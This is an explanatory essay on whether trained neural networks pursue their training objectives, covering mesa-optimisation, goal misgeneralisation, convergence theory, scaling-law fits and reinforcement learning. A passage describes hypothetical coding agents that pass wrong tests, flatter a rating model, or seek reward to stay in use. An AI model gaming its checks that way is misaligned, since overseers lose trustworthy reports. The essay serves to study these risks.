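# Do trained neural networks optimise the objectives they are trained on?

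## What it means for a network to optimise its training objective

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input (a photograph, a passage of text, the state of a game) and uses its parameters to calculate an output (a label, a next word, a move). Developers set the parameters by choosing a training objective, a number that measures how good the outputs are, and running a program that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve that number. The number is called a loss if lower is better, such as the average error on a collection of labelled photographs, and a reward if higher is better, such as the points collected in a game.

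People often say that a trained network "minimises its loss" or "maximises its reward". This can mean that the training program adjusted the parameters to improve the score, that the resulting score is good, or that the finished network pursues a low loss or high reward when it acts. Anyone predicting how a network will behave in a situation that training didn't cover needs to know which of these is true of it.

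### How training changes a network

The usual training program is gradient descent, which computes how steeply the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. Suppose a network had a single parameter θ and its loss were (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the slope is −6, so with a step size of 0.1 the next value is 0.6 and the one after that is 1.08. The values gradually approach 3, where the loss is zero. If the objective is a reward, the program moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. Optimisation pressure is the push that training exerts on the parameters, whether to lower a loss or raise a reward.

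The initialisation is the set of parameter values from which training starts. These may be random numbers or the parameters of a network that has already been trained, as when developers take a language model that has learned to predict text (a pretrained model) and train it further on a reward. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose and gradient descent does not change. They include the learning rate, which is the step size; the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step; and the weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. The training distribution is the set of situations on which the network is scored during training, together with how often each one occurs.

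In reinforcement learning the output is an action and the objective is a reward. The network computes a policy, a rule that turns a situation into probabilities of actions. The reward usually comes from a game, a suite of tests or a human rater, and one cannot take the slope of a human rater. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a way round this, a class of rules called REINFORCE. They belong to the policy gradient family, methods that make sampled actions more or less likely according to the reward they brought. The network samples an action from its policy, a reward comes back, and the parameters change as follows:

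change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

In symbols, this is Δθ = α · r · ∇θ log πθ(a | s), where α is the learning rate, r the reward, π the policy, a the action and s the situation. The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the sampled action more probable. The reward scales the step, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

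A single training step can be worked through for a policy that chooses between two actions, A and B. Its only parameters are two raw scores, or logits, one for each action. An action's probability is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity over both actions, so logits of 0 and 0 give each action a probability of 0.50. Suppose the policy samples A, the reward is 1, and the learning rate is 1. The gradient of A's log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's. The logits therefore become 0.5 and −0.5, and A's probability rises to 0.73. A reward of 0 would have left the logits unchanged, and a reward of −1 would have lowered A's probability to 0.27. If the policy samples A again and receives another reward of 1, A's probability rises to about 0.82. This gain is smaller than the first because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more certain.

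Williams proved that, if every parameter has the same learning rate, the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient of the expected reward. In the example, if A gives a reward of 1 and B gives none, half of the draws change the logits by 0.5 and −0.5 and the other half leave them unchanged. The average change is 0.25 and −0.25, which equals the gradient of the expected reward at that point. The theorem concerns the direction of the average step and doesn't establish where a long run of steps ends up. Results that guarantee a good outcome require further conditions.

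The network did not receive the reward of 1 as an input in this calculation. After the network acted, a program outside the policy multiplied the update by the reward. If that program is switched off, the policy keeps choosing A with the probability it had at the last step. Designers can also feed the reward to the network as an input, and a language model's training text may well have discussed rewards, but the update rule requires neither.

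### Three questions inside one word

The claim that a network "optimises its training objective" can now come apart into three questions:

- Does training reach the best score that this network could reach? The shortfall, if there is one, is the optimisation error. A network with no shortfall has reached optimality.
- Does the score determine which network comes out? Where many different networks score equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere, the situation is one of underspecification, the word that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, put into their title.
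- What does the finished network pursue when it acts? It might be the score, or something else, or nothing at all.

Today's language models probably have a good deal of optimisation error with respect to their rewards. According to Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many of them likely finish reinforcement learning without ever having tried certain tricks that would have earned more reward. This is a judgement about current training runs, and the size of the error has not been measured. The update in the formula above multiplies a reward by the gradient for the action taken, so it cannot reinforce a trick the policy never tried. Such models stay closer to the pretrained network's behaviour than the reward function alone would suggest.

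Underspecification can be complete even where the optimisation error is zero. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door. In those mazes this is the same as a reward of 1 for reaching something red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things both get full marks. Put them in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, and they walk off in different directions. More training in the old mazes would not help, since neither agent has anything left to gain there. What decides between them is the inductive bias of the set-up, which is the tendency of an architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well,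 along with the initialisation and plain luck. Luck has a place even in the two-action example. If A and B both pay 1, the score gives no ground for preferring either, and yet the first draw takes whichever action it happens to be to 0.73. (Williams's full rule subtracts a baseline from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 1 this particular accident would not happen.)

A network's score on its training objective doesn't reliably show whether the network pursues that objective. An image classifier can have almost no error on its photographs without having low error, or anything else, as a goal, because it just computes a label and stops. A chess program that searches through possible moves for a winning line does have winning as its goal, even though it may play far from perfectly.

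Sometimes pursuing the goal that developers intended even lowers reward. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model that rates its work. Some of the tests are wrong. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests will score below one that also passes the wrong ones and flatters the rating model. Several different motivations could produce the top score. The agent might seek reward for its own sake, it might want something in the distant future and seek reward in order to stay in use, or it might have many narrow drives, each rewarded in a different part of training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* raises the concern that behaviour that is nearly identical in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the system is in use.

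### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Much of the confusion comes from the word "agent". Williams calls each unit in the network a learning agent, where "agent" means the whole arrangement, including the rule for changing weights. An agent in this sense does have the objective of finding the weights with the highest expected reward. That is the training algorithm's target, and it can be read off the update rule. The trained policy's target is whatever the policy's own computation steers towards, if anything, and it doesn't appear anywhere in the training code. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what a system is optimised to do and what it optimises for. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger said that the difference between the loss function and the objective a model follows internally is one of the main distinctions the paper tries to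 draw.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) makes the same point against the popular comparison with dog training. In that comparison, the dog likes biscuits, sits in order to get one, and learns that sitting gets it a biscuit. In Ringer's version, someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none of them has ever had a biscuit. From the policy's perspective, if it has one, an episode starts, some actions follow, everything stops, and the next episode starts with slightly different parameters and no memory of the last.

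Ringer goes on to say that a learned goal will obviously be something other than getting more reward, because the model does not see the reward. This does not follow, because a network can form a concept of something that never appears among its inputs, and if acting on that concept brought high scores, training would strengthen it like any other. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes the more careful claim that running a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximise reward. The multiplier in the formula supports no stronger claim than this. Whether reward becomes the goal in practice depends on what the network already computes and what training happens to reinforce.

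Douglas, in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, generalises the contrast. Something may be very good at bringing about an outcome because its behaviour was selected for doing so, or because predictions about how to reach the outcome guide its behaviour. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria are an example of selection, and a hacker looking for a way into a secure system is an example of prediction. Douglas classes gradient descent on Atari games as selection, a tree search that plays Connect Four as prediction, and AlphaZero, a game-playing system that trains its network on the results of its own play, as a mixture. When circumstances change, a planner with a decent model of the new circumstances can find new ways to reach the same outcome, whereas selected behaviour continues even if it no longer brings that outcome about.

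One reader of Douglas's essay objected that gradient descent is not selection, because it has no population of candidates, no variation and no culling. Another replied that one may think of it as choosing, at every step, among all the small changes it could make. The objection is right about the mechanism, and it also counts against Ringer's hundred dogs, since ordinary training reshapes one network and does not breed from many. It weakens the contrast with planning less. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* contrasts an outer optimisation process, which evaluates the actual consequences of particular runs, with a planner, which models the consequences it expects and searches for better ones. REINFORCE evaluates actual consequences whether or not gradient descent counts as selection, and the policy it trains may or may not plan.

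### Mesa-optimisers, proxies and goal misgeneralisation

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the network is one level below the training algorithm.) Their standard example of something that is not an optimiser is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but does not search for anything; its designer did the searching. On this definition, whether a network is a mesa-optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone cannot show that it is one.

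A mesa-optimiser brings a second objective into the picture, and Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

O_base is the training objective and O_mesa the internal one. In the upper line, training selects the parameters θ whose policy scores best on the training objective. In the lower line, the network selects the policy that scores best on its own objective. Both lines are idealised, since they assume that each search succeeds completely. O_mesa does not appear in the upper line because the internal objective affects the training score only through the behaviour it produces. Any internal objective that produces the same behaviour in training therefore scores equally well.

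Suppose that in the training environment, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else can light the lamp, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network whose goal is to maximise button presses and one whose goal is to maximise lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The data contain evidence that the lamp is what is rewarded, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But a training process that scores only what the network does cannot use that evidence to distinguish the two networks, because they behave identically.

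The button press here is a proxy, a feature or goal that went along with high scores in training but is not the objective itself. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans well as long as the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, but when it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil. They expect proxies to be common because pursuing a proxy can take less reasoning than pursuing the objective. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly lower their chance of reproducing twenty years later before trying to avoid one. Disliking pain takes much less reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution only an evocative analogy, though, and the idea that gradient descent favours proxies for the same reason is a hypothesis that experiments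 have to test.

The definition of a mesa-optimiser has also drawn the opposite objection, that it leaves out too much. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) considers a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and calculates its steering from fixed formulae. It doesn't search through alternatives, so under the definition it is not an optimiser and has no goal, yet it hits the target. (Demski uses "selection" more broadly than Douglas, for any process that can try out and score many options, including a chess program's search through moves.) Hubinger and colleagues partly concede the point in a footnote, saying it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. A researcher who found no search inside a network could not rule out that it would steer effectively towards something its developers did not want.

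A looser sense of "goal" is often more useful. When Mallen and Shlegeris attribute a motivation to a model, they mean that the attribution helps predict which outputs follow from which inputs. They do not claim that any part of the network corresponds to the motivation. Most experiments observe behaviour, so their results can usually support only this looser sense.

This sense is also needed for goal misgeneralisation, which is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. Competence distinguishes it from an ordinary failure to generalise. If the agent from the red-door mazes bumps into walls when the doors are blue, its navigation skill has failed to carry over. It shows goal misgeneralisation if it instead takes the shortest route past the blue door to a red vase, because it still navigates well but pursues the wrong goal.

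## Mathematics of supervised training: which solutions gradient descent reaches

In supervised training, every input comes with a correct output, and the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. This includes next-word prediction, because the text contains the correct next word. The network's outputs don't affect which examples come next, so training aims to minimise one fixed function of the parameters. This makes supervised training the easiest setting in which to study whether training reaches the lowest possible loss and, when many networks share that loss, which of them it produces.

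### Whether training reaches the minimum

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameter values. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, following the slope downhill in small enough steps leads to the lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so it can have local minima, points where no small change lowers the loss even though much better parameters exist elsewhere.

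*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) constructs such a trap out of ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and output zero for a negative one. The weights are set so that every unit outputs zero on at least half of the training examples, and the network classifies the rest correctly by a wide enough margin that widening it further would not reduce the loss. Small changes to the weights do not affect the output on the first group, so the gradient is exactly zero and training stops with a loss above one half. In another of the paper's examples, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, very probably ends in a local minimum if the network is small enough, and in a global minimum, where the loss is lowest, if it is large enough.

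Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They start the hidden weights at random, set each output weight to +1 or −1 at random and leave it there, and train the hidden weights on n examples with a squared-error loss. The proof follows the network's predictions and not its weights. Write u for the list of predictions on the n training inputs and y for the list of correct outputs. With very small steps,

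rate of change of u = H · (y − u)

H is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is how much a correction on example j shifts the prediction on example i. The smallest eigenvalue of H is the rate at which the slowest-shrinking combination of errors shrinks. If it stays above some positive number, every error shrinks exponentially towards zero. Two identical inputs would make it zero, which is consistent with the fact that no network can give the same input two different labels. Du and colleagues therefore assume that no two inputs are parallel, and show that the smallest eigenvalue is then positive at the start of training.

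The proof must also show that H stays close to its initial value during training, so that the errors keep shrinking. This holds if the network is very wide. Each weight then needs to move only a little, because many small changes add up in the output. Such small moves rarely switch a unit on or off for a given example, and H depends only on the inputs and on which units are on. The theorem requires a width of order n⁶, multiplied by other factors, and for a thousand examples n⁶ is already 10¹⁸. Practical networks fit their data with far fewer units, so this width is sufficient but far from necessary. Du and colleagues expected a finer analysis to reduce it.

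Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had already found a similar structure in networks of any depth by letting the width of every hidden layer go to infinity. Their kernel extends H to any two inputs, inside or outside the training set. Its value is the sum, over all parameters, of the output's slope with respect to that parameter on one input times the same slope on the other. In a network of finite width, this value changes as the parameters change. In the infinite limit, it is determined by the architecture and the scale of the initial weights, and stays constant throughout training. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, though not in the parameters. With a constant kernel, training therefore brings the outputs to the loss's global minimum, provided that the kernel is positive definite (the counterpart of a positive smallest eigenvalue). Jacot and colleagues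 prove that it is for inputs on a sphere and activation functions that are not polynomials. They also assume that the activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU, though they think the results would hold without this assumption.

Training that is guaranteed to succeed eventually can still progress very slowly. With squared-error loss, the error splits into components, and a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). By time 10, a component with eigenvalue 1 has fallen to 0.005% of its initial size, while one with eigenvalue 0.001 is still at 99%. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, since the slow components may be mostly noise.

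These proofs hold whatever the labels are. Experimenters had earlier replaced the correct labels of a training set with random ones and found that networks still reached zero training loss. The theorem of Du and colleagues covers this case. A network can thus reach the best possible training score without learning any pattern that holds outside the training set.

Gradient descent can also fail without getting stuck in a local minimum. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on strings of d bits. The label was +1 if the string had an even number of ones in a randomly chosen subset of positions, and −1 if the number was odd. The subset was not given to the network. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, enough to compute the label exactly for any subset. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the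 network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a network that computes the parity of a subset with one wrong position is no more accurate than random guessing. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which subset is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that its variance across the possible subsets is at most G²/2^d, where G limits how strongly the network's output depends on its parameters. At d = 30, the denominator is about a billion. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help. Yet linear algebra modulo 2 easily recovers the subset from a few dozen examples.

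*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that the failure to learn parities is specific to gradient descent as people ordinarily run it. The paper proves that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps from a carefully constructed initialisation that does not depend on the target parity.

The parity result is compatible with the theorem of Du and colleagues because the two concern different losses. The theorem guarantees a low loss on the n training examples, even if they are bit strings labelled by parity. A wide enough network can memorise a few thousand such strings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study the loss averaged over all strings, of which there are about a billion at d = 30, and memorising a few thousand barely changes that loss.

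Another of their experiments shows how much the training signal matters. The input was a set of k small images, each with a line sloping up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. Trained on that label alone, the network learned more slowly as k rose, until it made no progress even with 20,000 training steps. When they also trained the part of the network that reads single images to tell whether each line sloped up or down, 2,500 steps gave much better results. The final task and the architecture's ability to perform it were the same in both cases.

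### Which minimum training reaches

Most networks have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, so the zero-loss solutions form a surface. In the smallest case, a model has two weights and outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2 on an input (x1, x2). Suppose its only training example is the input (1, 2) with correct output 5. Then every pair of weights on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5 fits the example perfectly.

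Under the loss ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)², the gradient is the error multiplied by (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). At a learning rate of 0.1, weights that start at (0, 0) move to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the error each time, and end at (1, 2). Weights that start at (3, 0) end at (3.4, 0.8). Both solutions have zero loss, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second 3.4.

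The quantity 2·w1 − w2 is 0 throughout the first run and 6 throughout the second. The training example contains no information about this quantity, so it stays at its initial value. Geometrically, gradient descent on a linear model stops at the zero-loss point nearest to where it started. All zero-loss points have the same loss, so this bias towards the nearest one comes from the training method. It is a small, exactly solvable case of inductive bias.

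Weight decay removes the dependence on the starting point. With a penalty of 0.005·(w1² + w2²) added to the loss, both runs eventually reach (0.998, 1.996). At a learning rate of 0.1, the component of the weights that the data do not constrain shrinks by 0.1% per step, so it takes about 700 steps to halve. A run from (3, 0) that stops after 100 steps still has most of that component left.

### Lazy and rich training

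In a linear model the scale of the starting weights matters only through where they happen to lie. In a network with more than one layer it can change the kind of solution that training reaches, even if the network outputs zero at the start in every case. To see this, keep the same training example but build each weight out of two parameters, w1 = u1² − v1² and w2 = u2² − v2². Start all four parameters at the same value s. The two squares cancel, so w1 and w2 are both 0 whatever s is. For very small steps one can solve for the end point exactly. The effective weights always satisfy w1 + 2·w2 = 5, but they depend on s:

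| Starting scale s | Final w1 | Final w2 | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 0.02 |

At s = 10 the parameters hardly move, with u1 going from 10 to about 10.025. Over such a small range the squares are almost linear, and the network reaches the same solution as the plain linear model. At s = 0.01 the parameter u2 has to grow from 0.01 to about 1.58. Each parameter grows in proportion to its own size and to the strength of its input. The second input is twice as strong, so u2's lead compounds, and u2 accounts for nearly all of the fit before u1 has grown much. The trained network therefore uses both inputs when the starting weights are large, but relies almost entirely on the more useful input when they are small. Woodworth and colleagues analysed networks of this type in 2020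 and called the regime of small starting weights "rich".

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) defines the opposite regime, lazy training, as the case in which a model behaves like its linearisation around the initialisation, the straight-line approximation that is accurate for small parameter changes. The paper shows that multiplying the output by a large enough factor puts essentially any model in this regime, provided the output is close to zero at the start. Large random starting weights have the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network.

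The convergence proofs on the previous pages apply to the lazy regime. Du and colleagues' proof relies on the weights staying near their starting values, and the constant kernel of Jacot and colleagues is what a linearised model would have. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) still counts the kernel theory among the most successful tools for analysing how networks train and generalise. But the assumption that makes the mathematics tractable also removes most of the change inside the network, which one would want to understand when asking what a network has learned to compute. Jacot and colleagues point out, however, that in their limit the hidden units collectively shift by a significant amount, although each one shifts very little.

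### Minima that the learning rate rules out

Close to a minimum, the loss along its steepest direction looks like a parabola. One step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − (learning rate × curvature), where the curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The distance shrinks if this product is below 2, but if it is above 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. Training can therefore settle only in minima whose curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate.

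In the plain two-weight model the curvature is 5 at every zero-loss point, so the learning rate affects only whether training converges. If each weight is instead the square of a parameter, w1 = u1² and w2 = u2², the curvature at a zero-loss point is 4·w1 + 16·w2, which is 28 at (3, 1) and 36 at (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.06, training can settle only where the curvature is below 33.3. A run can therefore settle at (3, 1), but one that comes near (1, 2) moves away again, its distance from that point growing by 16% per step. Every solution where training can settle at this learning rate has w1 above 1.67, and so predicts more than 1.67 on the input (1, 0). At a learning rate of 0.05 the limit is 40, and every solution with two positive weights is stable. The learning rate, which people usually choose for speed, can thus rule out some of the possible behaviour on new inputs.

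The calculation identifies places where a run cannot stay, but gives much less information about where it goes instead. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when ordinary networks are trained on the whole data set at every step, the curvature tends to rise until it is close to the limit of 2 divided by the learning rate. It then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. On a true parabola, training would diverge above this limit, so the shape of the loss further from the minimum must prevent this.

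### Bad minima in real image classifiers

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, looked for the two-weight effect in standard image networks. They first trained a network to memorise randomly labelled copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out, then used plain SGD to train it from those weights on the correct labels. For example, they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. It reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs whether it started from random weights or from the weights that had memorised random labels. On new photographs, it scored 84.8% when it started from random weights and 56.0% when it started from the memorised labels.

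Their measurements of distance fit the geometry of the small example. Plain SGD moved the weights by 0.95 times the size of the final weights from a random start, but by only 0.21 times from the bad start. From the bad start, it changed the memorising network just enough to fit the correct labels and stopped at a nearby solution.

Weight decay also had roughly the same effect in the real networks as in the two-weight case. Adding a penalty on squared weights to plain SGD raised the test accuracy of networks trained from the bad start to 83.2%, compared with 87.4% for networks trained from a random start with the same penalty. Randomly cropping and flipping the images as well almost eliminated the difference, with accuracies of 94.2% from the bad start and 94.7% from a random start.

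Outside such demonstrations, nobody trains a classifier on nonsense first, and networks that start from different random weights usually do about equally well on new data of the same kind. Liu and colleagues also used only standard learning-rate schedules, and say that an unusual one might let plain SGD escape. Their experiment does show that very different networks can get a perfect training score, and that the starting weights can determine which one training reaches. This matters for language models because their reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained network.

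### How far a language model is from its best loss

For a language model the minimum is not zero. Its loss on a token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have a positive average loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs that separates this floor from the rest:

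loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible part of the loss. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The paper is best known for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula is also called Chinchilla.

The original fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original team had averaged the fitting errors where it should have summed them, and its optimiser stopped too early. The faulty fit implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was the best use of a computing budget, although Chinchilla itself had only 20. The corrected fit gives around 20:

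loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, N^0.3478 is about 5,900 and D^0.3658 about 27,700. Dividing gives the parts below, next to those from the original fit with its unrounded values:

| Part of the loss | Corrected fit | Original fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.817 | 1.693 |
| Due to model size | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Due to limited data | 0.075 | 0.142 |
| Total | 1.974 | 1.921 |

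Only the 0.075 is optimisation error, the shortfall from the best score the same network could reach, measured here on text in general. The 1.817 is the floor for any predictor, and according to the formula, even the best possible setting of 70 billion parameters would have the 0.081 of excess loss. Because of the remaining 0.075, the trained model typically gives the right token about 7% less probability than the best network of its size would. The formula doesn't separate the effect of too few examples from that of too few training steps. If training passes over each token once, adding tokens adds both examples and steps.

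The true optimisation error could be larger than 0.075. The fit estimates the size term by extrapolating to unlimited data under one training recipe. If gradient descent misses some solution however much data it has, as it appears to with long parities, the fit counts the resulting loss under model size or in the floor, because that loss does not fall as D grows. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) similarly cautions that badly chosen learning rates and batch sizes can change the apparent shape of the whole loss surface.

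The split between the floor and the contribution of size and data is also less certain than the total. Videau and colleagues fitted the same formula to nearly the same Chinchilla measurements, with different fitting settings, and got a floor of 1.91. If the total stayed at 1.974, this floor would leave less than half of the 0.157 that the corrected fit assigns to size and data together. When they added an interaction between size and data to the formula, the floor was 1.85. On a different collection of runs, adding the interaction lowered the floor from 0.45 to 0.03, but they do not take this to mean that the data are almost fully predictable. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the measurements determine the total but not how much of it is constant.

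Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined the fitting step, a minimisation over five parameters. On four published collections of runs, the standard procedure ended between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible fitting error. On synthetic data, they found two fits within 1% of the optimum whose estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss, at 300 times the scale of the data, differed by a factor of about 75. So even a five-parameter problem can have both optimisation error and underspecification. The practical advice has been more robust than the fitted parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and reached the same guidance for dividing a compute budget between model size and data.

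Developers deliberately leave much of the data term in place. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* agrees with earlier work that training a large model to its lowest possible loss wastes compute that would be better used on a model of a different size. By the corrected formula, training Chinchilla on ten times as many tokens would reduce its data term from 0.075 to 0.032 but take ten times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers train some small models far beyond that ratio because small models take little compute to run.

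### What the theorems leave open about large networks

The guarantees hold for networks of enormous or infinite width trained by plain gradient descent in small steps. Language models are trained differently. Videau and colleagues, for example, used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, with weight decay and a learning rate that rises and then falls along a cosine curve. Nor can direct measurement show how close such a run comes to the lowest reachable loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei could bracket the true minimum of their fitting problem because they searched the whole space of five parameters, discarding regions that provably held nothing better. The computation their method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. No one knows the lowest reachable loss for a network with billions of parameters, and the 0.075 above is an extrapolation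 from smaller runs.

A model with a small average gap can still have large gaps on some tokens. An excess loss of 0.075 per token could be spread evenly, which would be hardly noticeable, or it could come entirely from one token in a hundred with an excess of 7.5 each. On those tokens, the model would give the right token about 1/1,800 of the probability it should. If those are the tokens where the model decides whether to run a destructive command, we can infer very little from the average about how it will behave there.

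The theorems also describe a network by its outputs and by how far its weights have moved, and we can't infer a goal from either. To predict whether the red-door mazes of Hubinger and colleagues would produce an agent that heads for doors or one that heads for red things, we would need to know which solution is closer to the initial weights, or which remains stable at the learning rate used. Nobody can yet read a network's weights in those terms. Most language models in use have also been trained further on a reward. In that training, the network's own actions determine which examples it learns from, so it lacks the fixed training set that the convergence proofs rely on.

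## Mathematics of reinforcement learning: when training reaches an optimal policy

A reinforcement learner learns from the results of its own actions, so once it stops trying an action, it gets no more evidence about that action and can't correct a poor early estimate. Theorems that guarantee a good result therefore have to assume that the learner keeps trying every action, or that it has information about what the untried actions would have brought.

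Most of these theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards from any state.

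### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Value iteration finds an optimal policy by calculation and needs complete knowledge of the MDP. It keeps a table with an estimated value V for every state, and repeatedly replaces each entry:

V(s) ← the largest, over actions a, of [r(s, a) + γ · average V of the next state]

Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps bring it below 1% of its initial size, whatever the table's starting values. The initialisation therefore has no lasting effect, unlike in the two-weight model of supervised training.

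Q-learning does without that knowledge. Its table has an entry Q(s, a) for every action in every state, and each step moves one entry towards what the learner has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed (for example, 1, 1/2, 1/3, ...).

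The exploration condition is easy to violate. Take a maze of forking corridors with no way back, where one exit pays 1, another pays 10 and ordinary moves pay nothing. Set every entry of the table to −1, which is pessimistic because no route is that bad, and let the learner always choose the action with the highest entry. On its first walk every fork is a tie, so it wanders at random and, say, comes out at the exit that pays 1. Each update along the way has raised an entry above −1. On the second walk the learner prefers those entries to the untried ones, takes the same route and raises them again. It repeats its first rewarded path for ever and never finds the 10. A learner that chose at random one time in ten would find it eventually. (Alex Turner, whose theorems about power come later in this section, has also used the exploration condition to argue that trained agents need not come to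 want reward.)

Replacing the table with a network removes the guarantee even if the learner explores everything. Suppose there are two states with one action each, the first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. A network with a single weight w estimates their values as w and 2w, so w = 0 gives the correct value of zero for both. Start at w = 1 with γ = 0.9. Both states then have a target of 1.8, so the first estimate is 0.8 too low and the second is 0.2 too high. The second estimate is twice as sensitive to w, so the combined push on w is 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 upwards. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 4% every time training updates both states, without limit. This happens because the estimates share a weight, so raising the first also raises the second by twice as much, whereas correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged.

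Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Agarwal and colleagues proved that for softmax policies, which have a logit for each action, gradient ascent on the expected reward converges to an optimal policy. This needed proof because the expected reward is not a concave function of the logits, so gradient ascent could have got stuck at a suboptimal policy. Mei and colleagues showed in 2020 that the gap between the policy's expected reward and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. Both results assume a separate logit for every action in every state, exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. The rate also contains a constant that depends on the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. If that probability becomes very small, convergence is still guaranteed but may take extremely long.

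### How a good action can delay a better one

A policy with three actions is enough to produce such a wait. Let the rewards be 0.9, 1 and 0, and let V be the policy's current average reward. With exact gradients, the logit of action a changes at the rate

π(a) · (r(a) − V)

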